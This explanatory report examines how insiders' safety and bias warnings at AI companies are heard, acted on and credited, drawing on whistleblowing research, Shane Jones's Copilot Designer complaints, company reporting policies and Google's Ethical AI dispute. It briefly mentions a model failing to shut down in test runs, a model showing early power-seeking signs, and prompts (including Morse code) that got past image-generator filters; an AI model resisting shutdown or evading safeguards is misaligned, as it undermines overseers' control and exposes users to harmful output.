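# How internal safety and bias warnings at AI companies gain recognition, influence and credit

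## What an internal warning is, and what it means for one to succeed

An internal warning is a statement that one of an AI company's systems, plans or practices may cause harm, made by someone who works for or with the company. The speaker may be an engineer, a contractor who tests chatbots, an ethics researcher or a chief scientist. The word "internal" refers to the speaker's relationship to the company, so a warning is still internal if the speaker takes it to a newspaper.

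Insiders matter because the people a system harms often cannot tell that it has harmed them. In September 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a charge against Facebook over a tool that let employers show job advertisements only to men. Its lawyer had trouble identifying plaintiffs, since a woman who never saw an advertisement for a roofing job did not know she had missed one. The legal scholar Sonia Katyal recounts the case in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*UCLA Law Review*, 2019). She adds that courts and researchers cannot examine many algorithms because companies own them as trade secrets, and she proposes whistleblower protection as one way around this secrecy.

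### Recognition, influence and credit

A warning can succeed in three ways, and it can easily succeed in one without the others. Recognition means other people notice the warning and take it seriously, inside the company or in public. Influence means the warning changes a decision. Credit means people attribute the warning to the person who gave it.

Suppose a tester finds that a chatbot's safeguards fail when users write in Swahili. Her manager adds the fault to a list of fixes, and the company delays the release by three weeks, telling customers it needed time for final checks. She had influence, but almost nobody will know her name. At another company, a researcher resigns over a companion app for teenagers, gives television interviews for a month, and is quoted by senators. The app still ships on schedule and unchanged, so he has recognition and credit without influence.

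People can also get credit years later for a warning that their company ignored. For example, an analyst writes a memo showing that a hiring tool ranks women below equally qualified men, and nobody answers it. Four years later, after the tool has sorted a few million applications, lawyers find the memo during a lawsuit and newspapers credit her with seeing the problem first. Sometimes the wrong person gets the credit. A contractor reports a flaw, a famous scientist at the same firm repeats the point in a speech, the firm fixes the flaw, and the public thanks the scientist.

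Influence is by far the hardest of these to establish, because it depends on what would have happened without the warning. The release in the tester's case might have been delayed anyway by a shortage of computing power. Usually only the company has the records that would show whether a warning changed the outcome, and it may have reasons to exaggerate the warning's effect (to look responsible) or understate it (to avoid admitting that it nearly shipped something dangerous). Recognition and credit leave public traces, so anyone who judges warnings by their fame will miss cases like the tester's. A warning can also succeed in all these ways and still be wrong, since a false alarm can delay a harmless product and make its author famous.

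There is some old evidence about which kind of success insiders care about. *Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) draws on a 1981 survey of 12,000 randomly chosen US federal employees, of whom 65% responded. About 80% of respondents put the prospect that speaking up would change something among their two most important considerations, while about 40% chose protection from retaliation. People may flatter themselves when they describe their own motives, and civil servants in 1981 differ from AI researchers. But the paper also cites two studies in which people's willingness to complain again was closely tied to whether they thought managers' attitudes had changed, and not to whether they had suffered retaliation. This suggests that influence matters more than protection from retaliation, at least to people who have already spoken up once.

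Credit is more awkward to seek, because a company that knows who gave a warning can also punish that person. People who report anonymously choose to give up credit, and they are sometimes believed less as a result.

### Whistleblowing and its neighbours

Near and Miceli also wrote the definition of whistleblowing that most later research uses: a current or former member of an organisation discloses "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under the employer's control to someone who may be able to act on the disclosure. They count people whose actions the organisation controls as members, which would include many of the contractors who label data and test models.

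A whistleblower, in Near and Miceli's sense, lacks the authority to stop the practice they report, so an executive who uses their own authority to cancel a launch is not one. Reporting can, however, be part of a whistleblower's job. Near and Miceli give the example of a Defense Department auditor who said that his superiors had transferred him against his will after he reported overcharging for aircraft parts. People employed by AI companies to test models for dangerous behaviour are in much the same position, because colleagues with a launch date may prefer that they find none.

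The word "illegitimate" is the hardest part of the definition to apply to AI. Near and Miceli take it from the sociologist Max Weber, for whom an organisation's authority to do something depends on its members and society accepting the action as appropriate. On their account, an employee who only suggests improvements to actions she dislikes is engaged in another form of dissent. A researcher might write a memo objecting that her company is training more capable models faster than it can make them safe. The company is probably not breaking the law. Her memo is whistleblowing if she thinks no company has the right to take such a risk, but another form of dissent if she thinks the pace is a poor choice that management has the right to make. If two colleagues sign the same memo, only one of them may be a whistleblower. Because the definition leaves that judgement to the observer, it is useful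 for studying why people speak up but much less useful for deciding a legal case. "Internal warning" is the broader term and covers both colleagues.

Scholars also disagree about who has to hear the complaint. Some count only disclosures to outsiders. Others count a complaint to anyone beyond the immediate supervisor, because they see going around the chain of command as a way of going public. Near and Miceli lean towards the broad view, but they leave open whether internal and external complaints work alike. *Internal Reporting*, by the business-ethics group Ethical Systems, uses "internal reporting" for telling someone inside the organisation and "external whistle blowing" for going to the press or a government agency. It describes external whistle blowing as a common result of suppressing internal reports, since bad practices tend to get worse where organisations punish such reports, until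 someone feels morally compelled to go outside. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* contains a narrower definition, which requires the release of non-public information, as a moral protest, outside the normal channels. That would exclude a bias researcher who works entirely from published data.

A hypothetical example shows how the related terms differ. An evaluator discovers that her company told customers about a safety test it never ran.

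- If she tells the head of safety or calls the company's hotline, she is reporting internally.
- If she takes the evidence to a regulator, she is blowing the whistle in everybody's sense of the term.
- If she sends a journalist the launch schedule because she enjoys being a source, she is leaking. Leaking means passing on confidential material without permission, whatever the material and whatever the motive.
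- If she argues in a meeting that the company's test, even when properly run, sets too low a bar, she is dissenting.
- If she writes an article calling for a law on safety testing and uses only public facts, that is public advocacy, and an outsider could have written it.

Leaking and whistleblowing overlap because evidence of wrongdoing is often confidential, and each side in a dispute tends to choose the word that suits it. In October 2026, three fired OpenAI workers said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

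### Exit, voice and loyalty

The basic terms for studying discontent come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm's product gets worse, its customers can buy elsewhere, which he called exit, or complain to get the product fixed, which he called voice. Employees and citizens face the same choice. When people leave, management learns that something is wrong but not what it is, whereas complaints come with reasons. Hirschman thought that the easier it is to leave, the less likely people are to speak. Loyalty, meaning attachment to the organisation, makes people slower to leave and so gives voice more time to work. In Near and Miceli's reading of Hirschman, whistleblowing is a form of voice, though the whistleblower may already have left the organisation.

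Hirschman's example of a declining public school carries over to AI companies rather well. The parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools first, and the school loses exactly the people who could have explained what had gone wrong. It has public funding, so their departure costs it little and it has no financial reason to improve. Safety researchers, too, have skills that other employers want. If the model holds for them, those whom a company's conduct troubles most will tend to go early, and the colleagues who remain will on average object less. (Shares that an employee forfeits by leaving early pull the other way.)

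Hirschman's model needs adjusting to fit employment. He assumed that a firm would want to know why its customers were complaining. But a manager has more power over an employee than a shop has over a customer, and may see a complaint as disloyal, in which case a loyal employee keeps quiet. Later scholars added "neglect" or "toleration" for people who stay, see the problem and say nothing.

Exit and voice can also work together. Hirschman accepted this in 1993, after reconsidering East Germany in 1989, where the flood of people leaving the country helped prompt protests by those who wanted to stay. A resignation with a public explanation combines the two, and AI researchers have adopted it. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quitting within the same week in February 2026. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic later that year,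 he said that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. This was unusually frank recognition, but a colleague's admission does not by itself change any decision.

### Two kinds of concern, and who can stop a release

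Most internal warnings at AI companies concern either harm that a system is doing now or a catastrophe that a more capable system might cause. Warnings about present harm usually come from ethics or "responsible AI" teams and are mainly about bias. Katyal describes an early case that journalists outside the company exposed. In 2016 Facebook sorted its users by "ethnic affinity" and let advertisers exclude some of the groups from their advertisements. The company first defended the categories as helpful to users, then removed them about three months later for housing, credit and employment advertising.

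Warnings about catastrophe, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control, usually come from safety or alignment teams. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for the state's governor, states that powerful AI without proper safeguards could do severe and sometimes irreversible harm, and that experts disagree about how likely this is.

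Bias and safety warnings rest on different evidence. An ethics team can run a hiring tool on pairs of matching CVs and show the gap between men and women. A safety team has test results from today's models and an argument about next year's. If the ethics team prevails, the gap shrinks and everybody can measure it. Influence and credit are harder to demonstrate for a safety team, because its success means the predicted harm doesn't occur, and a sceptic can always reply that it wouldn't have occurred anyway. The teams' work also overlaps. A chatbot that encourages a distressed user to hurt himself is doing present harm, and a safety team may well be the one to deal with it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend whistleblower protection as a means of transparency without favouring either kind of warning. The gaps in public knowledge they want to close include how companies acquire data, how they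 test models before release and what the models do afterwards.

Neither sort of team normally decides whether a product ships. Each usually sits below a head of research, policy or product, then the chief executive, then the board. In 2020, Google's Ethical AI team was part of the research division, which Jeff Dean ran. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or someone he designates then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Since September 2024, a committee of OpenAI's board has also had the power to delay a launch over safety concerns. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 gave the decision jointly to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer".

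The people who find a problem can advise, but those who can halt a release are also responsible for revenue and the company's competitive position. A warning gains influence when one of these decision-makers finds it convincing, or when someone outside the company who can pressure them learns of it.

### Main events, 2018 to 2026

In *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»*, Nikitas (2026) lists Coxon alongside nine other scientists who had quit and warned about AI by September 2026. Dismissals, open letters and laws are also part of this history.

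- **March 2018:** Christopher Wylie, formerly of the political data firm Cambridge Analytica, discloses its harvesting of about 50 million Facebook profiles.
- **April 2018:** Thousands of Google employees protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage.
- **December 2020:** Timnit Gebru, co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, leaves; she says that Google fired her, and Google says that she resigned.
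- **February 2021:** Google fires Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader.
- **October 2021:** Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, reveals herself as the source of a large set of internal documents.
- **July 2022:** Google fires Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had said publicly that its LaMDA chatbot was sentient.
- **May 2023:** Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, announces that he has left Google and speaks about the dangers of AI.
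- **November 2023:** OpenAI's board dismisses the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within a week.
- **March 2024:** Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, writes to the Federal Trade Commission about harmful output from the company's image generator.
- **May 2024:** Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, leave the company.
- **June 2024:** Current and former employees of AI companies publish the "Right to Warn" letter.
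- **September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, an AI safety bill with whistleblower protections.
- **September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, which protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks.
- **February 2026:** Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resign in public.
- **September 2026:** News of Coxon's resignation from Anthropic breaks.
- **October 2026:** Three former OpenAI employees and the company publicly dispute why it fired them.

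## How a concern travels inside a company and where it stops

Inside an AI company, a concern usually has to get through four stages before it changes anything. Someone notices a possible harm, that person tells a manager, the manager passes the concern to a reviewer or committee, and an executive decides what to do. The concern can stop at any stage without anyone having considered and rejected it.

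Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, left an unusually detailed record of how one concern traveled inside the company. From December 2023 to March 2024 he objected to Copilot Designer, a Microsoft tool that uses OpenAI's DALL·E 3 model to make pictures from written prompts. He did not work on the tool and tested it on his own initiative. His letters give his side, and Microsoft disputes parts of it.

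### Noticing a harm

Jones found two separate problems. In early December 2023 he discovered a way around some of the model's guardrails, the filters that are supposed to stop it from producing violent or sexual images. During further testing, he also saw Copilot Designer produce such images when the user had not asked for them. He attached an internal post with examples to *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), his letter to a committee of Microsoft's board. In one example, the prompt "car accident" had produced an image of a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of a car.

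Microsoft and OpenAI later denied that the first problem existed. OpenAI had already described the second in October 2023 in DALL·E 3's system card, a document that sets out a model's tests and known faults. According to the card, an early version of the model sometimes responded to harmless prompts with suggestive content, especially in pictures of women. Jones still had to persuade people that this fault was bad enough to act on, but not that it was real.

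Employees often have much less evidence. Suppose a model fails to shut down when instructed in three of 500 test runs. The cause could be a bug in the test, so a careful researcher will sensibly want to rerun it before alarming anybody. But if the company is about to release the model, the better evidence may come too late to affect the release.

Other concerns are too broad to report as a fault. For *It's about power* (2023), David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software workers and interviewed 21, across five continents, about the ethical concerns they had encountered at work. These ranged from simple bugs to doubts about whether their industry should exist. An engineer can file a bug report about a face-recognition system that fails on dark skin, but she has no equivalent way to report that she thinks nobody should build the system.

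### Telling a manager

Jones told his leadership team about the guardrail problem on 1 December 2023. Many employees never raise their concerns with management. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, in fields such as consulting and financial services, for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). Of these, 85% recalled at least one time they felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. About 30% said they kept quiet because others would see them as troublemakers or complainers, about 25% because speaking up would be futile, and slightly fewer because they feared punishment.

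The 85% doesn't mean that most concerns go unspoken, because the sample is small and the figure includes anyone who stayed silent even once in their career. The reasons people gave for staying silent are more useful. Company policies on raising concerns focus on forbidding retaliation, which addresses only one of those reasons. An employee who is sure she won't be fired may still keep quiet because she doesn't want to be the person who always objects at launch meetings. The importance people gave to futility is also consistent with Near and Miceli's survey of US federal employees.

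Morrison and Milliken's *Organizational Silence* (2000) offers a theory of how silence spreads from individuals to whole organisations. The silence starts with managers who dislike negative feedback and believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers keep decisions to themselves, set up few ways for bad news to reach them, and react badly when it does. Employees see a manager react this way to a colleague, talk about it, and come to share the belief that speaking up is pointless or dangerous. New recruits then learn the belief without testing it. The paper has no data of its own, but it explains how a company could fall silent without punishing many people. For example, a team of 30 may stop raising concerns after one researcher raises an alarm and then loses her place on a project.

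Amy Edmondson defines psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a plan, without suffering for it. In a study of hospital nursing units published in 1996, she expected the better-led units to make fewer medication errors but found that they had higher recorded error rates. She attributed this to nurses in those units being more willing to report errors. Her 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company found that members of psychologically safe teams did more of what she called learning behaviour, such as asking for help and discussing mistakes, and that teams with more of this behaviour performed better. These findings are correlations, and good performance may itself make people feel safe.

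The hospital result makes it hard to judge an AI company by the number of concerns its staff raise. Five reports a year might mean that little is wrong or that people have given up on reporting problems. Psychological safety also varies between teams in the same company, so a chief executive who sincerely welcomes criticism can't guarantee that a research lead four levels down does too.

Circumstances outside the workplace also hold people back. Many of the engineers whom Widder and colleagues studied felt unable to resolve their concerns, even though their skills were in demand. Savings, dependants and immigration status affected what they dared to do. A worker whose visa depends on her job takes a bigger risk by arguing with her manager than a colleague who could live on his shares for a year.

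### Finding someone who owns the problem

Jones's managers listened and told him to use Report It Now, Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. He got a reply the same day. GeekWire's *Microsoft AI engineer says company thwarted attempt to expose DALL-E 3 safety* reprints the reply, in which the responder explained that the team monitored Microsoft's own network and accounts for cyber threats and that his report seemed to affect neither. The responder then suggested he try OpenAI's website and closed the case.

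Jones sent the details to OpenAI on 9 December and says that he heard nothing. OpenAI says that it investigated the report immediately and found that the technique did not get past its safety systems. Microsoft says the same about its own products, and that a senior product leader also passed Jones's feedback to OpenAI. Jones's and OpenAI's accounts can both be true, since a company can investigate a report promptly without telling the person who sent it. But without a reply, Jones could not tell whether OpenAI had checked and rejected his claim or ignored it.

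The reply from Report It Now wasn't unreasonable either, because the report did not describe a security incident as the security team understood the term. But Microsoft was selling a product that ran on another company's model, and each group Jones approached could treat the fault as somebody else's.

Microsoft also had an Office of Responsible AI, which seemed more relevant to the problem. Jones wrote to the board that the office's reporting address forwarded messages to five employees. People who wrote to it got no tracking number, and he knew of no deadline for a reply. In a meeting with a senior leader responsible for Copilot Designer, he learned that the office did not pass reports about the product to the people who made it. He compared this unfavourably with cyber security, where Microsoft had decades of practice in tracking reports from arrival to repair.

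Interviews at other companies suggest that such gaps were common. Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people working on responsible AI at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Many said that nobody clearly owned the work, so it fell to individuals who cared about it, often on top of their official jobs. Organisations tended to act when the press or a regulator pushed them.

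For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development, and found a problem that Jones did not have. Frequent reorganisations kept breaking up the relationships these workers depended on. An ethics specialist might spend six months persuading a product manager to test for bias, then find that the manager had moved and the replacement had never heard of the agreement. The specialists relied on such personal agreements more than most employees do because they had little formal authority.

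### The decision to ship

By February 2024, Jones was taking his concerns to Microsoft's senior leaders. He published a post on an internal channel meant for communicating with them, calling for the company to withdraw Copilot Designer temporarily, and it received more than 70,000 views. When the company would not withdraw the tool, he asked it to add a warning and change the Android app's age rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". By his account, Microsoft did neither and meanwhile advertised Copilot during the Super Bowl. Jones had gained more recognition than most internal critics, but he had not yet seen his warnings influence the company.

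Ali and colleagues help to explain why executives tend to decide this way even when they accept that a fault exists. The companies they studied organised work around product launches, so an ethics specialist who found a problem late was asking everyone else to miss a launch date. The companies also rewarded staff for improving metrics, and ethical improvements are hard to measure. If a manager delays an image generator by a month, the lost users appear in that quarter's report, but no report counts the children who were spared a disturbing picture. Rakova and colleagues heard similar complaints that measures of success left out responsible-AI work.

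These studies are fairly old for this field. Most of their interviews took place before companies began publishing safety frameworks and speak-up policies. They cover mostly ethics and software workers and include little about people who test models for catastrophic risks. More recent figures are scarce. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, has developed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey covers what stops people from speaking up and how companies evaluate their concerns, and AIWI plans to publish a report.

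### What happened when Jones went outside

Jones had taken his concern outside Microsoft well before his internal post. On 14 December 2023 he published a letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL·E 3. He told his managers about it because Microsoft had an observer's seat on that board. His manager soon told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted the letter removed at once and would explain why later. He deleted it and says he never received an explanation.

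In late January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread online, and the news site 404 Media linked them to a group that used Microsoft's image tool, among other tools. Jones wrote to members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general that this was the kind of abuse he had warned about. On 6 March he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

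Microsoft replied that Jones had skipped a step in reporting his concerns. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that the company said it appreciated his testing and had recommended that he use its "robust internal reporting channels". Microsoft had earlier said that this would have let it test his claims before he went public. Jones pointed to his Report It Now submission and the message closing it. Microsoft's finding that his technique did not defeat its filters, if correct, resolves his first concern but not his second, about harmful images from harmless prompts, because producing those images required no technique.

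Microsoft then changed the product. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) lists newly blocked prompts, including "pro choice", which had produced some of the images that Jones complained about, and requests for teenagers playing assassins with rifles. The generator still produced violent car crashes and Disney characters. A spokesperson said that the company adjusted its filters continually, so the letters may not have caused the change. Given the timing, they probably had something to do with it, since Jones had previously reported the pictures of armed teenagers internally and Microsoft had not fixed them. But by then he also had journalists and a regulator behind him.

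AIWI's case study *Shane Jones* records that Jones kept working at Microsoft and that the company never withdrew Copilot Designer. OpenAI met him to discuss his concerns and later thanked him publicly for finding another flaw, which let users get forbidden pictures by writing prompts in Morse code. In his letter to Microsoft's board, Jones cited Google as a better example because it had quickly stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after offensive results. But Google, too, acted after the pictures had made headlines.

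### Hotlines and written policies

Since then, several AI companies have set up or described more formal ways to raise concerns. In April 2024, OpenAI opened its Integrity Line, a hotline that accepts anonymous reports at any hour. In October 2024, after a public row over its exit contracts, it published its rules for raising concerns. It replaced them with a much longer version in January 2026.

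The new version, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), covers contractors as well as employees and treats two kinds of report very differently. One kind is about misconduct, which means breaking the law or company policy. OpenAI aims to acknowledge these reports within two business days, assigns an investigator after checking for conflicts of interest, and normally gives an update within 30 days. For some complaints, including retaliation, it may check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

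OpenAI defines an "AI Safety Concern" as a good-faith worry that a model or product could harm someone. It prefers staff to raise these concerns in ordinary meetings, but they can also go to the Compliance team, directly or through the Integrity Line. Compliance then consults experts and may pass a concern to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. It aims to find out whether "the right decision makers" are deciding with enough information, and does not treat the process as a formal investigation.

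OpenAI's Compliance process checks whether the right people have made an informed decision, which is a narrower question than most people with a safety concern will be asking. A researcher might believe, for example, that OpenAI is about to release a model with weak protection against biological misuse. If the executives haven't seen her test results, Compliance can help a great deal by showing them the results. If they have seen the results and want to release the model anyway, Compliance can conclude that the right people have made a business decision and close the matter. She may get further by showing that someone intentionally broke a safety policy, because OpenAI counts that as misconduct and investigates it.

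People who report a concern can stay anonymous throughout, and OpenAI says it cannot use the hotline's metadata to identify them. A report may not reach anyone independent of management, because company staff decide whether to tell the board's audit committee about serious misconduct or its safety committee about a safety concern. Employees can also go to a regulator without telling OpenAI first.

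Anthropic's published route is narrower. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the December 2025 version of the policy, which covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic had separate, unpublished policies for other misconduct. Staff can report anonymously through software from an outside supplier, NAVEX, and reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders.

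This puts the report in front of someone who knows the rules thoroughly and has the power to act, so it can't get lost as Jones's did. But the same officer helps to approve model releases, so a report that Anthropic has broken its rules may well concern a decision he approved. The policy sent complaints about the officer himself to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic had promised a way to escalate such complaints to at least one board member, and she met that requirement because she was also a director. But she was a senior executive and the chief executive's sister, and this route offered employees no one outside management.

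Other companies have disclosed less. In answers collected for Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), part of the non-profit's safety index of AI companies, Google pointed to its public code of conduct and several internal policies. In an earlier round, Future of Life Institute (2025) asked xAI why it kept its policy private, and xAI replied that the policy applied only to its employees. As of January 2026, AIWI still listed Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta as not having published their whistleblowing policies. California now requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for reporting certain catastrophic risks, so these companies should have one, whether or not they publish its details.

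### Internal audit and ethics boards

Internal audit, an older idea from corporate governance, would send reports to people whom the executives don't control. An internal audit team checks whether a company's ways of managing risk work. It sits inside the company but answers to the board of directors. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes the team as a contact point for whistleblowers. In the paper's example, an engineer thinks that a model shows early signs of seeking power, and the research lead threatens to fire him if he says so. The engineer could take the evidence to the auditors, who could take it to the board without the sensitive details leaving the company.

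Schuett admits that this is not a typical job for internal auditors, that senior managers often find informal ways to influence them, and that few people understand both auditing and AI. The last problem seems the most serious, because an auditor trained on financial controls would have to ask the research lead's own team what the engineer's evidence meant.

An ethics board is a group of insiders or outsiders that a company appoints to promote ethical behaviour. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, suggest that it could receive reports from employees, bring them to the board of directors, and advise the employees on finding a lawyer or even going to the press. They say that employees must know about this role and trust the ethics board, and that at least one member needs relevant experience. They also warn that doing this badly could easily make things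 worse.

The record of company ethics boards does not inspire much trust. Google closed its external AI council in 2019, a week after announcing it, following protests over some of the members. Nine of the eleven members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police cameras, resigned in 2022 because the company had announced plans for Taser-carrying drones in schools without consulting them. An employee has reason to doubt that a board left out of such a large decision could do much about a concern she brought to it.

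### How outside assessors mark the companies

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, including speak-up culture. On that criterion, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, each got 90%. Microsoft and xAI got 75%, OpenAI got 25%, and most of the others got 10% or less. Microsoft had the highest score for internal audit, at 50%, and seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, got zero.

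These marks measure what a company has promised in one document. OpenAI lost points because its framework contained no commitment against retaliation, although its separate policy on raising concerns explicitly forbids it. xAI scored three times as much for promises in its framework while keeping its whistleblowing policy private. Microsoft earned its 75% for stating that staff could use existing reporting channels, anonymously and with protection from retaliation. It may have improved those channels since Jones used them, but the score doesn't measure that. Stelling and colleagues caution that documented commitments may not match practice.

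AIWI sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the 2024 version of its policy for raising concerns. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new version wholly or partly met eight of them, and called it the most comprehensive policy that any frontier AI company had published. But it found no way to appeal an outcome, no clear evidence that Compliance was independent of the legal department and the executives, and no sign that OpenAI would report how people used the system. AIWI campaigns for companies to publish these policies, so it has some reason to favor those that do, but readers can check the gaps it lists against the policy's text.

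AIWI would like companies to go further and publish how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous and how often reporters suffer retaliation. These figures would improve on scoring documents, though Edmondson's study of nurses is a reason not to treat a low number of reports as good news. The share of reporters who stay anonymous might be more informative, since people who trust their managers have less need to hide their names. Anthropic has committed to monitoring its system, with internal and external reviews.

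### The companies' case for keeping concerns inside

Companies have decent reasons for wanting to hear a concern before the public does. OpenAI argues that judging a safety concern takes a lot of context that colleagues have and outsiders lack. For example, a worrying test result may come from a version of the model that the company has already abandoned. Companies also want to protect trade secrets, and the web page introducing OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* grants that executives rightly fear staff who release such secrets in the name of whistleblowing. Some information is also dangerous to make public, such as a working method for getting weapons advice out of a chatbot.

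Jones's case gives this argument some support. Security researchers commonly allow a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. Jones went public five days after reporting a flaw to OpenAI. He did not explain how the technique worked, so he gave attackers little help, but a company could fairly say that five days was not much time to investigate and reply.

The argument depends, however, on somebody inside dealing with the concern. James Ball, the journalist who wrote the Transformer article, has found that whistleblowers usually come to the press as a last resort, after raising the matter informally more than once and then trying an official channel. AIWI, summarizing its case studies, likewise found that most people had first raised their concerns internally and that external reports usually came after this had failed. Neither source can show how often internal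 channels fail, because concerns that a company resolves quietly seldom become case studies.

Reporting internally first also carries a risk for the employee. AIWI cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, in which about 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, as had 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. Because most whistleblowers start internally, people who did so would make up most of the retaliation cases even if it added no danger. The two percentages also describe different groups, so the gap between them is only suggestive. Still, a company can't punish someone for a complaint it doesn't know about, so reporting internally might be riskier.

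## Company control over what researchers publish: Google's Ethical AI team

Researchers at AI companies can raise a concern by publishing a paper about it, which most of their colleagues can't do. Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, says in Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* that the team sometimes published as a deliberate strategy. If managers would not listen, the team put out a paper, outsiders took notice, and Google then made changes internally. The strategy depended on Google allowing publication, and in November 2020 Google ordered Gebru to withdraw a paper.

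### Why companies review papers

In publication review, a company checks its researchers' papers before they go to a journal or conference. Companies have good reasons for it. A paper about a search engine might reveal how the engine ranks pages. A mistaken result embarrasses the employer as well as the authors, and a careless sentence about where training data came from could be cited in a lawsuit.

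But a reviewer can use any of these reasons to hold back a finding that is merely unwelcome. Suppose researchers find that their company's speech recogniser makes twice as many errors for speakers from Lagos as for speakers from London. A reviewer reasonably asks for tests on three more accents. The tests take two months, the conference deadline passes, and the product launches. Nobody has rejected the paper, and even the reviewer may not know whether he would have asked for the same tests if the results had been favourable.

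Gebru's team had a similar dispute in spring 2020. Gebru wanted to use a public dataset from Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, to study whether its system detected pedestrians of different skin tones equally well. Google's lawyers asked the researchers to speak to Waymo first. Waymo's staff asked why they were interested in skin colour and what they would do with the results, and the meetings dragged on for months. Waymo said it wanted any conclusions to be "reliable, meaningful and accurate", which could have reflected either caution or obstruction.

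Google's ordinary review of research papers looked for problems such as disclosed trade secrets. In about June 2020 the company added a second check for "sensitive topics", according to Dave and Dastin's Reuters article *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020). Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on these topics, which included China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services, according to VOA Learning English. Google explained on an internal page that seemingly inoffensive projects increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. In at least three cases, it asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. Dave and Dastin also quote a senior manager who told researchers on a content recommendation study to "take great care to strike a positive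 tone".

### What the "Stochastic Parrots" paper argued

The paper that Google tried to stop grew out of advice from Jeff Dean, the head of its AI research. In Gebru's performance review that spring, he helped her get a promotion and suggested that she work with colleagues developing large language models, so that the models followed Google's AI principles. A language model is a program trained to predict text, and Google's model BERT already helped power its search engine. Gebru and Mitchell wrote about the risks of such models with three other Google researchers and outside co-authors including Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. They surveyed published research and did not run experiments on Google's products.

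The final version of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues that a huge collection of web text does not necessarily represent humanity. OpenAI gathered the training data for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit. A 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. The makers of another large dataset discarded every page containing any of about 400 mostly sexual words, which probably removed pages written by and for gay people along with the pornography. A model trained on the remaining text picks up its prejudices, and nobody can properly check a dataset that is too large to document. The paper recommends collecting only as much data as a project can document.

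"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also objects to the environmental harm of training large language models. It cites an earlier study by Emma Strubell and colleagues, which estimated that training one model, with an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. The paper points out that the benefits go mostly to people who are already well off, while residents of the Maldives may lose their islands to rising seas and have no comparable models in their own language.

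The "stochastic parrot" of the title is a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. People assume that someone wrote a fluent text and meant it, so they trust fluent text that a machine produced. In 2017, for example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

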